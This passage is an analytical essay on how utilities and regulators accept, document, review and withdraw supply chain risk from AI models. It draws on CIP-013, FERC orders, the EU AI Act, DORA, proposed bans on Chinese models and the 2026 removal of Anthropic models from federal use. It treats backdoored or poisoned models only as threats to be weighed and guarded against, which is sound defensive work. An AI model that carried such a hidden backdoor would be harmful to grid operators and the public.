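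Suppose a utility has two devices that can't run antivirus software. One has internet access, and the other is behind a locked door on a network with no internet connection. The utility might buy an intrusion detector for the first and decide that the second doesn't need one. It would then have accepted a small residual risk to the second device and still complied. Alrich says the same reasoning applies to CIP-013, because all of it is risk-based. *CIP Supply Chain Cyber Security Requirement in Depth* (2019), published by ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional bodies, also describes the standard as risk-based, though its author offers this as a personal opinion.

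Alrich sees two occasions for accepting risk. A utility may leave a risk out of its plan because it is unlikely at any supplier, such as the risk that a supplier connects to the internet without a firewall. The utility may also find during a purchase that a supplier has a serious weakness, apply what safeguards it can, and document its acceptance of the remaining risk. Alrich considers lack of money a valid reason for accepting risk in the second case.

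In Order 706, FERC bases its discussion of risk acceptance on interconnection and the lack of outside control. It doesn't mention ownership, though Alrich explains the order by saying that no single organisation owns the grid, so none can accept a risk to it. If ownership were the objection, it would apply equally to CIP-013, since a risk-based standard doesn't give anyone ownership of the grid. Alrich's argument is stronger if it relies on FERC's reasoning, because a regulator can supervise risk acceptances that utilities write down.

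The argument seems right as a reading of the standard. The utility has to identify and assess supply chain risks and put six specified controls in place, and a utility that does so complies even if some risk remains. But the argument doesn't address FERC's wider concern, because a risk-based standard still leaves one company to judge a risk that others share.

Alrich's advice about unlikely risks is also unsafe for critical uses. It treats an unlikely risk as already mitigated, with no need to mention it in the plan. The utility estimated a 0.5% annual chance of a targeted attack on its control-room assistant, which most people would call low, but it was three times the limit. A utility should leave a risk out only if both its likelihood and its impact justify it. Otherwise the most serious risks may be left out of the plan without anyone having accepted them, much as Brown predicted.

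### The revision of CIP-013

Under the existing CIP-013 standard, a utility can identify a supply chain risk and do nothing about it. In Energy Central's *FERC orders major changes in CIP-013*, Alrich compares this to seeing a runaway truck and staying in its path because the law doesn't require moving. Alrich had heard of utilities that sent security questionnaires to their suppliers and largely ignored the answers.

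In Order No. 912, FERC (2025) told NERC to close this gap by requiring utilities to have a process to "document, track, and respond to all identified supply chain risks". NERC's draft of the next version, CIP-013-4, uses nearly the same words. *2025-06 Project Update* (Johnson, 2026) gives 21 May 2027 as the deadline for completing the standard. The standard takes effect at least 18 months after approval, so if NERC finishes at the deadline, the new duties can't begin before 2029.

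FERC asks utilities to assess each risk and the existing controls, then decide on the appropriate response. It neither lists acceptance as a response nor forbids it, so Alrich may go too far in reading "respond" as "mitigate" and concluding that doing nothing will no longer be allowed. In its proposal for the order, FERC had pointed to NIST's risk management framework, and NIST counts acceptance as one way to respond. NERC also expects some risks to continue. Its *Project 2025-06 FAQ Document* (2026) says a utility with products that no longer receive security patches should identify the risks of keeping them and its strategy for managing those risks, but doesn't say the utility must scrap them.

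Most likely, a utility is allowed to accept a supply chain risk if it has considered the safeguards and documents the decision, but not to ignore a risk it has found. This is an inference from the order and the draft, so a utility should ask its regional body before relying on it.

A duty to respond to identified risks could also give a utility a reason to identify fewer. Alrich suspects that company lawyers have already told staff not to look beyond the six mandatory controls. The draft limits the duty to risks found through the required assessments, so if an assessment doesn't cover poisoned training data, the utility would have no duty to respond to that risk.

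CIP-013 also leaves out some systems. It applies to equipment with a high or medium impact on the grid, so it doesn't cover the meeting summariser on an office computer. Whether it covers the control-room assistant could depend on where the assistant runs. The draft extends the standard to other devices inside the protected network around such equipment, which would probably include a server running the assistant there, even if the server controls nothing. A server outside that network might not be covered, even though control-room staff follow the assistant's advice. The utility should apply the same care in both cases, because a bad recommendation can do the same harm wherever the server is.

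### Who signs inside the organisation

Where the law leaves the decision to a federal agency, NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) assigns it to an authorising official, a senior official who takes formal responsibility for running a system at an acceptable level of risk. The official receives the security plan, the assessors' findings and a list of unresolved weaknesses, then either authorises the system or refuses. Staff may prepare these documents, but the official can't delegate the decision.

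The framework directs the official to consider risks to individuals, other organisations and the nation as well as to the agency. This partly addresses the problem of harm to outsiders, although the official still works for the agency that wants the system. Officials from several agencies may jointly authorise a shared system.

A project team shouldn't accept the risk of its own system, because it has an incentive to approve it. The team gets credit this year if the assistant goes live on time, but a backdoor may do no harm for five years, by which time the team has moved on. The team has also spent months making the system work, so even honest members are likely to judge the evidence generously.

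The opposite problem occurs when managers decide and a junior analyst signs. Alrich describes a security specialist who wants to stop a risky purchase but can't prove that the product contains a backdoor. The managers insist on buying it, and the specialist can document the acceptance or look for another job. In that case the managers have accepted the risk, so one of them should sign. The specialist can record their disagreement and list the safeguards that the managers declined to buy.

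More critical uses need more senior sign-off, partly because the person who accepts a risk should be able to do something else about it. A department head may have no budget for a $400,000 fallback and no power to cancel the project, which leaves approval as the only realistic choice. A senior executive can pay for the fallback, delay the system or drop it, and can also see whether other departments have accepted risks from the same model. The utility might divide the authority like this:

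| Criticality | Example | Who may accept the residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Meeting summaries on an isolated machine | The head of the department that uses them |
| Moderate | Meeting summaries on a computer that holds customer records | The executive in charge of customer data |
| High | Control-room assistant | The chief executive, after a review by people outside the project |
| Highest | Autonomous grid control | The board, after an outside review, and only if the regulator allows it |

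The drawback of having a chief executive accept the risk is that they know less about model files than the engineers do and may sign whatever they are sent. The utility can make this less likely by sending up only a few decisions, each with a plain statement of who could be hurt. NIST's catalogue of controls requires independent assessors for moderate- and high-impact systems, which gives the person signing evidence from outside the project team.

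Under CIP-013, the signature instead covers the plan as a whole. The *Supply Chain Cyber Security Risk Management Plan* (2024) of the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power, a city utility, requires a designated senior manager or delegate to approve the plan at least once every 15 months. That person can approve it without examining each risk that staff later accept under it. A utility that relies on this signature should therefore say in the plan which AI uses need a separate decision.

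### Residual risk in European law

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including those used as safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. Under Article 9, the provider (the organisation that develops the system or markets it under its own name) must run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights as far as technically feasible through design, add controls for the risks it can't eliminate, and give users the information they need. The residual risk from each hazard and from the system overall must then be "judged to be acceptable".

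Article 9 therefore permits residual risk, but only after the provider has tried to reduce it. It doesn't define "acceptable" or set a numerical limit, but it requires tests against metrics and thresholds that the provider has set beforehand, which makes it harder to choose a limit to suit the result. Article 15 separately requires protection against attacks such as data poisoning.

An operator that buys a finished system is a "deployer" under the Act. It has to follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system and monitor how it works, but the provider makes the main judgement about residual risk. A utility that downloads a general model and builds its own control-room assistant becomes the provider if the assistant counts as high-risk, and then has to meet Article 9 itself.

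These duties don't apply yet because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

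The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes a bank's management body ultimately responsible for technology risk, including how much of it the bank will tolerate. The bank remains fully responsible for meeting its own duties when it buys a service from another company, including an AI vendor.

The detailed rules under DORA require a bank to name who may accept residual risks that exceed its tolerance, and to keep an inventory of accepted risks with the reasons. NIST reserves acceptance for risks within tolerance. DORA's approach is more realistic about what managers do under pressure, and a supervisor can read the inventory. But it works only if exceptions stay rare, because a bank with fifty accepted risks above its tolerance has in practice raised its tolerance without saying so.

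### Whether to bar a whole class of models

A government can also remove the choice to accept a risk by barring a supplier or a type of model. In November 2026, after a seven-month investigation, the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party proposed this for Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the 12 recommendations in their joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) include barring the models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

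The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to remove, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

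Companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and perform nearly as well as the leading American ones. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one of the models could take six months. Both companies said they had paid the developers nothing. The committees accept that user data is much less likely to go straight to China when a company hosts the model on American servers.

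*US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an August article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites industry experts who call the investigation political and say it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

Only some of the concerns in the House report bear on an operator's decision. The report accuses Chinese developers of copying American models, and it describes attackers who used a DeepSeek model to help break into South Korean banks. Those are reasons for governments to worry, but running a model that criminals also use doesn't make a utility easier to attack. Two other warnings from the House Homeland Security Committee matter more to the utility, that the models' behaviour may differ in ways ordinary evaluations don't detect and that developers increasingly answer to Beijing. A state could order a developer to plant a backdoor, which would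 raise both the likelihood of an attempted attack and its chance of success. The report's foreword doesn't cite a backdoor found in a Chinese model's weights.

A ban has some advantages over case-by-case judgement. It is simple to state, it doesn't depend on each utility's ability to find a backdoor, and it can prevent thousands of separate decisions from creating the kind of dependence Huawei's customers had. Operators also have a reason to undercount harm that falls on others, though Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, overstated this when he told Smalley that companies and utilities will "ignore security and safety issues" to save money upfront.

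Origin is a crude measure of risk, however. An attacker from any country can put poisoned text on a web page that an American developer later collects. A ban also needs reliable records of what each model derives from, so the chairmen also want an AI bill of materials. The burden of the ban would fall on users of cheap models, because the report concedes that American developers don't yet offer an open-weight model that competes on price and performance.

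The proposed ban on using the models in sensitive infrastructure functions matches the criticality of the use. It seems justified for a control room, where the possible harm is large and nobody can rule out a backdoor. The proposed ban on using them in any federal contract work seems harder to justify, because it would cover a contractor's meeting notes as well as its engineering and so remove much less risk for each use it stopped.

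Even where no ban exists, an operator should include the chance of one in its costs. In a hypothetical case, a Chinese model saves the utility $30,000 a year, replacing it would cost $200,000, and there is a 20% chance each year that a law will ban the model. The expected replacement cost is $40,000 a year, which is more than the saving.

Murali Bisa, who designs AI systems for utilities, proposes restricting models based on their training data instead of their country of origin. In T&D World's *Securing the Grid While Adopting AI*, Bisa writes that no model "trained on unknown data sources should ever process" data from the bulk electric system, the high-voltage part of the grid. A utility can meet this rule with a forecasting model trained on its own records. But most developers of large language models don't fully disclose their training data, so the rule would exclude most of those models,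 including American ones.

That may be the right result for the control-room assistant, but it seems too strict for a model that puts old maintenance reports into plain English on an isolated machine, because the model's output changes nothing on the grid, even though its data comes from there. The rule would work better if it depended on what the output can change.

### When reasonable decisions add up to an unreasonable risk

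Thapa and colleagues point out that a compromised AI supply chain can create common-mode risk across otherwise independent organisations. When risk is judged case by case, each organisation may judge its own correctly and still leave out what happens if they all fail together. Even a careful operator can't fix this weakness alone.

Suppose 40 utilities in a region use the same model for dispatch, and each subverted copy could take 100 megawatts off the grid. The region keeps 2 gigawatts of spare generation ready. If one utility's system fails, the spare generation covers the loss, and the utility loses $3 million. If all 40 fail at once, the grid loses 4 gigawatts, twice the spare generation. The region blacks out, and each utility and its customers together lose $30 million.

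With a limit of $100,000 a year, each utility would apply the T/C rule to its own $3 million loss and tolerate a 3.3% chance of compromise. But the compromise of a shared model would cost ten times as much per utility, so the limit should be 0.33%. If every utility accepts 3.3%, the true expected loss for the region is

3.3% × 40 × $30 million ≈ $40 million a year

although the 40 utilities' own calculations add up to only $4 million. Nobody made a mistake in the arithmetic. Each utility lacked a fact about the other 39, and a vendor that has renamed the model may not tell them.

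FERC has dealt with a similar problem for low-impact systems, which NERC defines as those whose failure alone would have little effect on the grid. FERC (2026) approved a standard, CIP-003-11, that adds protections for them, including checks on remote users, because an attacker might use many of them in a coordinated attack. Supply chain duties for these systems remain lighter. MRO's *Supply Chain Compromise*, from another of NERC's regional bodies, explains that the rules for low-impact sites focus on vendors' remote access, and FERC declined in Order 912 to extend CIP-013 to such sites. A model that runs at hundreds of them could therefore be a serious common-mode risk without any utility having to assess it under CIP-013.

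Somebody with a view of the whole region has to look for shared models. NERC could collect the names and origins of the models that utilities use, as it will collect their exceptions, and publish only totals. If no more than 20 of the 40 utilities ran the same model, the reserve would just cover a simultaneous failure. Using more models makes it more likely that an attacker compromises at least one, but in this example that risk is worth taking because several local failures are much less harmful than a blackout.

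DORA goes further for banks. Before a bank buys a technology service for an important function, it must consider how easily it could replace the provider and how much it already depends on that provider. EU authorities also directly oversee the providers they designate as critical to the financial sector. As a last resort, a bank's supervisor can order the bank to suspend its use of such a provider's service. No similar arrangement covers the AI models that US utilities share.

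### Operators without the money or staff

A small utility may accept a risk because it lacks the means to do anything else. It may have one person handling all its computer security, and a large vendor has little reason to answer that person's questions. Thapa and colleagues list staff shortages among the causes of slow response, and argue that weak response makes every other AI risk worse. A small utility might take all weekend to contain a compromise that a large one would contain in an hour.

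While preparing Order 912, FERC proposed that utilities verify what vendors told them about the vendors' own security. Associations of public power utilities replied that this would cost too much and that their members had too little influence over vendors. FERC dropped the requirement, although it agreed that relying on unchecked answers is a security risk. In effect, the regulator accepted that risk on behalf of the grid. This is consistent with its view in 2008 that a single utility shouldn't accept risk on the grid's behalf.

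The same associations suggested that NERC or the government approve a common set of security requirements for vendors. Others proposed a central library of vendor information, and FERC encouraged NERC to consider one. If a thorough assessment of an AI product costs $60,000, thirty small utilities could share it for $2,000 each, and a vendor is more likely to answer thirty customers than one. Alrich suggests that a utility without a programme start with about ten important risks from an existing industry list, because carrying out a small plan is better than leaving a complete one unfinished.

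Public money may also be needed where the harm would fall mostly on the public. Rural carriers that bought Huawei equipment saved money at first, and taxpayers later paid to replace it. Helping a small water company buy a safer model, or a simple fallback, could cost less than replacing the model later, though nobody has published figures for AI.

A small budget doesn't justify a higher risk limit, and some safeguards cost a small operator very little. The operator can keep the AI system away from its control equipment, refuse model files that can run code, and leave the most critical uses to people and conventional software.

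Sharing assessors creates a common-mode risk. If the assessors miss a backdoor, all thirty utilities will install the model wrongly believing it is safe, so each utility still needs a way to operate without it.

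## How to record, review and withdraw an acceptance

The utility has accepted an expected loss of $36,000 a year from load forecasting. A year from now, the people who made that decision may have left and the supplier may have replaced the model. Whoever judges whether the decision still holds will need the reasons for it as well as the result.

### What the record contains

Alrich asks a utility to record four items when it accepts a supply chain risk: a description of the risk, its original degree, the safeguards applied and how they reduce it, and the degree that remains. If the utility rejected a safeguard because of its price, Alrich wants it to say so in the record. This is good advice, partly because prices and budgets change. A successor who reads "too expensive in 2026" may ask for a new quote, but probably wouldn't after reading "not feasible".

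Those four items can prove to an auditor that somebody made a decision, but they aren't enough to review it. Alrich would rate the remaining risk as low, moderate or high, and expects the original risk to be "high" almost every time, so that entry gives a reviewer little information. Rough figures are better because later evidence can show that they were wrong. A reviewer also needs the use case and its criticality, the assumptions, an owner, an expiry date and the events that reopen the decision. For load forecasting, with invented details, the record might look like this:

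| Entry | Load forecasting |
|---|---|
| Use case | Day-ahead forecasts of demand, which staff use to buy electricity |
| Criticality | Moderate, for both failure and subversion |
| Component | The outside model, with its version and hash. Monitoring and dispatch run the same file |
| Risk | Somebody tampers with the model so that it gives false forecasts when the attacker chooses |
| Original degree | 2% a year × $3 million = $60,000 a year |
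| Safeguard applied | Signature checks, which cut the likelihood to 1.2% |
| Safeguard declined | Tests of each update, which would cost $60,000 a year and remove $18,000 of expected loss |
| Degree that remains | 1.2% × $3 million = $36,000 a year, against a limit of $100,000 |
| Assumptions | Staff see each forecast hours before they buy and can correct it. No other system acts on it |
| Break-even points | A likelihood of 3.3% a year, or a loss of $8.3 million |
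| Owner | The executive in charge of buying power, by name |
| Expiry | 30 November 2027 |
| Reopening events | A change to the model, its permissions, its connections or its supplier's ownership, or a reported compromise |
| Way out | The older statistical forecast, which staff last used alone for a week in August 2026 |

The break-even points are the values at which the expected loss would reach the limit if nothing else changed. The break-even likelihood is about 3.3% ($100,000 / $3 million), and the break-even loss is about $8.3 million ($100,000 / 1.2%). Calculating them in advance saves time later, because a reviewer can ask whether news could plausibly push either figure that far.

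The assumptions deserve the most attention. In an earlier example, a bad forecast cost $30 million when the grid was closest to its limits. The $3 million in the record is reasonable only if staff can catch and correct such a forecast. If they can't, the expected loss is 1.2% of $30 million, or $360,000 a year, and the utility should not have accepted the risk.

An expiry date helps only if something happens when it passes. The utility could require forecasting to return to the statistical method unless the owner renews the acceptance. Without such a rule, staff will probably keep using the AI system after the acceptance expires, since stopping is inconvenient and nobody has told them to.

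### Events that reopen the decision

Some changes can't wait for the expiry date. The utility needs a way to find out about each of them:

| Event | How the utility finds out | What it should check |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model | The hash changes, or the supplier gives the notice that the contract requires | Whether evidence about the old model applies to the new one |
| An adviser gets permission to act | Somebody requests the permission | The criticality rating, which may have relied on human review |
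| The system gains tools or data | Somebody requests a connection | What an attacker could now reach, and who can alter the new data |
| The supplier changes hands | News reports or a contract notice | Who controls the updates, and which government can give them orders |
| A compromise occurs elsewhere | Security warnings, compared with the AI bill of materials | Whether the utility has the same component or relies on the same supplier |

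A utility that buys a finished product can easily miss a change of model, because the vendor can replace the model without renaming the product. The contract should therefore require the vendor to give notice before the change.

If another company buys an AI vendor, it controls any model the vendor hosts from the first day, but it can't alter a copy that the utility runs itself until the next update. In *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (Dragos, 2026), Robert Lee, who heads Dragos, an industrial security company, predicts a shake-out among AI suppliers and urges operators to ask what their contracts guarantee if a vendor goes bankrupt or is bought.

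Most events won't require a full review. Suppose attackers compromise a library that resembles one the utility uses, and the engineers raise the likelihood for forecasting from 1.2% to 1.8%. The expected loss rises to $54,000, so the owner can record the change and keep using the model. If attackers had instead compromised another model from the same supplier, the likelihood could plausibly exceed 3.3%, and the utility should stop using its forecasting model until it knows more.

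The organisation should also reopen the decision when the people who run a safeguard leave. A signature check that nobody monitors may fail for months before anyone notices.

### How a use becomes more critical without a decision

The criticality of a use can rise through a series of small changes, none of which anybody would think of as a decision about risk. Suppose the purchasing team stops preparing its own forecast because the AI system's is usually better. A few months later, an engineer lets the purchasing software place small orders directly from the forecast. Then the dispatch team starts using the forecast as an input. With invented losses, and the likelihood still at 1.2%:

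| Change | Loss from a compromise | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in the record | $3 million | $36,000 |
| Staff stop preparing their own forecast | $5 million | $60,000 |
| Software buys directly from the forecast | $7 million | $84,000 |
| Dispatch uses the forecast | $9 million | $108,000 |

Each change adds only $24,000, so a reviewer who compares each one with the previous state could approve all three. The reviewer should compare the present use with the original record, because the three changes together add $72,000 and the total is over the limit.

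Lee describes a similar shift across industry. For years companies used machine learning for support work such as weather forecasts, but some early adopters are now putting AI directly in control of equipment, with early deployments and serious discussions about battery, solar and wind farms. This is one executive's observation, without a count, and Lee's company sells monitoring for such sites. Lee also says pressure from boards and investors shortens testing time, which would make unrecorded changes more likely.

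The utility can catch many of these changes by letting nobody grant the system a new permission or connection without updating the record. In the example, this rule would trigger a review for the second and third changes but not the first, because staff can become dependent on a system without changing any setting. A manager can cause this with one instruction. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an unnamed US official who refuses to look at work that staff have not run through AI at least once. To find this kind of dependence, the owner can ask the team to do the job without the system for one day each year.

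### Adding up risks that share a component

The utility's three applications of one outside model have a combined expected loss of $73,200 a year, within the $100,000 that it might set as the limit for that model. Now suppose ten more teams adopt the same model for small jobs. Each job has a 1% chance of a compromise that would cost $400,000, so each team records an expected loss of $4,000, a twenty-fifth of its limit. The total for the model is then

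$73,200 + 10 × $4,000 = $113,200

and the utility is over the limit for the shared model, although all 13 records look fine. The largest possible loss from one attack has grown too. A compromise that affected every application would once have cost about $6.2 million and would now cost about $10.2 million.

To see the total, the utility has to organise its records by component as well as by project. Each record should list the models and main libraries the system depends on, with their hashes where the utility has the files. Staff can then find all the records that share an item and add up both the expected losses and the losses from a simultaneous failure. It helps to name an owner for each widely used component, who must agree before a team adopts it. The owner can look across all 13 applications for the cheapest way to reduce the risk, which may not be in the team that applied last.

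Names are a weak basis for this search. In 2026, after a dispute described below, US agencies had to find out where they were using Claude, a family of models from the American company Anthropic. For *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*, FedScoop checked 20 agencies' published lists of AI uses for 2025 and found Claude or Anthropic in about half, which it considered almost certainly an undercount. The Treasury's list didn't mention Claude, although roughly 100 Treasury engineers were writing code with Anthropic's products. The Department of Veterans Affairs attributed one of its systems to Andesite AI, which used Claude through Amazon's cloud service, so a register that recorded only the vendor would have missed the model.

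### How acceptances go wrong

Managers at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency whose systems hold personal data such as social security numbers, are supposed to authorise each system before it runs, after a review of its safeguards. Federal Reserve OIG's *2025 Audit of the CFPB’s Information Security Program* found that the agency had let many authorisations lapse and relied instead on "risk acceptance memorandums" with no documented analysis of the risks. The auditors counted 35 systems with expired authorisations or none at all, according to Briefly's *US CFPB's infosec posture crumbles amid staff exodus*.

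Staff losses explain part of this. About 65 people supported the security programme at the start of 2025, two-thirds of them contractors, and within two months the agency had ended the contracts for monitoring and for testing safeguards. But the auditors also blamed a "historical reliance" on the memorandums, so the practice began before the cuts. The security chief still met the agency's system owners every week, which suggests that regular meetings do not replace a written analysis.

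The auditors told the CFPB to check whether each past memorandum rested on a complete review, and to add analysis or safeguards where it did not. They also wanted it to keep registers that combine and rank its risks. The CFPB agreed. In June 2026 the inspector general closed separate tests of three CFPB systems, and the Federal Reserve OIG's *Terminations of the 2025 Security Control Reviews for Three CFPB Systems* (2026) confirms that one of them had been running without an authorisation or an equivalent risk assessment. Although the audit was not about AI, an operator could neglect an acceptance for an AI model in the same way.

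The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handled an acceptance more carefully. Auditors had asked it to collect forms in which software suppliers attest that they develop their products securely. The NRC replied in December 2025 that it would stop pursuing the missing forms, had assessed the remaining risk as acceptable and had documented the decision, according to NRC OIG's *Performance Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Implementation* (2025). The White House withdrew the requirement in January 2026, and the auditors closed the matter.

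The NRC gave a reason and a date, which is more than the auditors found in many of the CFPB's memorandums. However, it closed the item on its list of weaknesses to fix because it had accepted the risk. The NRC promised to keep evaluating software risks by other means, but closing an item can remove the risk from the list that people review. Marking the item "accepted" and leaving it open until the expiry date is safer. The public reply also treats the missing forms as a single risk, whatever the software does. A missing form probably matters less for a calendar than for a program that handles reactor data.

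If an owner renews an acceptance with the same figures and evidence as last year, probably nobody reviewed it. An operator can check its own records for such renewals. It could also require each renewal to cite at least one piece of evidence from the past 12 months, such as a search of incident reports or the results of a drill. After a third renewal, the operator should treat the risk as permanent and ask whether it would accept it for ten years.

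Some risks have no record because nobody knew of the component. Participants in the workshop held by Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre described "shadow AI", models that staff build or use without oversight, and said that employees tend to bypass security policies to save time. The utility could pick 20 computers at random each quarter, list the AI models and services used on them, and count those that have no record. If it finds any, the register is incomplete.

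Teams may also lower a rating to avoid paying for safeguards. On the utility workbook's scoring sheet, 16 is the lowest total that triggers the deeper analysis. Many totals of 14 or 15 and hardly any of 16 or 17 would suggest that teams are adjusting their marks. Another sign is a rating that drops soon after a quote for safeguards arrives. Either could have an innocent explanation, so someone outside the team should rate a few of the uses again.

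### How to withdraw an acceptance

An owner who withdraws an acceptance has to add safeguards or stop using the component. Stopping should be much easier than starting. The utility might let any shift supervisor switch off the control-room assistant but require the chief executive's approval to turn it back on after a suspected compromise. Staff should keep a copy of the model and its logs, because investigators will need them to find the cause. Lee warns that many industrial operators already monitor their control networks too poorly to trace causes, and that AI will make tracing them harder.

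A week on the statistical forecast in mild weather is a weak test of the fallback, so the utility should repeat the exercise during a period of high demand. It should record how long the change took and how much worse the forecasts were, since withdrawing the acceptance would involve both the delay and the loss of accuracy.

In the Oxford and Plexal survey, 28% of respondents, about five people, said their organisations had changed vendors over trust or compliance. Some respondents shared an employer, so these people could have come from anywhere between one and five organisations. The survey is some evidence that withdrawals happen, but it doesn't show how often they happen or what they cost.

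### Removing a supplier at short notice

The US government's removal of Anthropic's models in 2026 is much better documented. Anthropic wanted its contracts to bar using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on using them for "all lawful purposes". On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's tools. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and gave the military six months to do the same.

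Nobody had found tampering. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that a California judge in August called the designation "unlawful retaliation". A month later an appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Whoever was right, the agencies had to replace a supplier quickly, and the difficulty depended on the use:

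| User | Time | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury, about 100 engineers writing code | Engineers soon had other tools | The department says they switched easily |
| State Department, internal chatbot | Staff with customised versions had until 6 March, one week | The new model's data ended in May 2024 instead of June 2025 |
| Pentagon, classified systems | About 90% complete by 10 September, after six and a half months | Some work done by hand, and some software rebuilt |

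The State Department could move fast because it had designed its chatbot to run on several models, as a source told FedScoop. But the switch left the chatbot with older data, as Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reports that it moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the older GPT-4.1.

The Pentagon had more to undo. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir software that the military uses for intelligence and targeting, contained many workflows built with Claude. Some staff went back to searching large datasets with Microsoft Excel. Joe Saunders, who heads a government contractor, called the cost of replacement "substantial" and expected new certification to take 12 to 18 months. Public accounts give no dollar total, though Anthropic's defence contract was worth $200 million.

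The Pentagon moved faster than Saunders expected. Emil Michael, its technology chief, told Vincent and other reporters in September that Maven had switched to new models months earlier and that many users preferred them. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that Sankar said in October that the replacement was complete and had no operational impact. Michael ran the policy and Sankar's company sells the system, so both had reasons to play down the trouble.

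Much of the delay came before anyone replaced a model. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* says that swapping models takes minutes, while retraining the people who rely on them takes much longer. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the deadline slipped from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September. The Air Force issued its own order only on 21 May, 83 days after the announcement. Its research laboratory formally notified contractors on 9 July and gave them until 1 August to find every use of Anthropic's products. This was difficult for companies that didn't know what their suppliers' software contained. An operator with a register organised by component could have skipped most of that search.

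Air Force Times also quotes staff who were "slow-rolling" the change because they preferred Claude or expected the two sides to settle. After a withdrawal, the utility should therefore check its network traffic and access keys to confirm that people have stopped using the component.

Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that a Pentagon unit could keep using Anthropic's models past the deadline only for mission-critical work with "no viable alternative", and only with an approved plan to reduce the risk. CBS News adds that one official, the chief information officer, could grant these exceptions. Under this rule, a suspect component stays longest where a compromise would do the most harm, though the rule is understandable because cutting off such work could lead to deaths. A utility can avoid this problem by refusing to accept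 any supply chain risk in a highly critical use until staff have shown that they can work without the component.

A supplier can also withdraw a model before the operator withdraws its acceptance. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the US government placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, and that the company responded by switching both off for every customer. An operator that holds its own copy of a model is safer from this kind of interruption, because the supplier can't switch the copy off.

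Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute. But keeping a second model ready costs money, and the utility has to vet it too. Suppose dispatch earns $750,000 a year, or $62,500 a month, after allowing for the slowdown from confirmation. Replacing its model would take six months without preparation and one month with a tested standby, so the standby would save about $312,500 each time the utility lost the model. If the standby costs $60,000 a year, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of losing the model is above about 19%. If forecasting earns $80,000 a year, the same standby would save only about $33,000 each time, so the utility should keep the statistical forecast in working order and not keep a second model.
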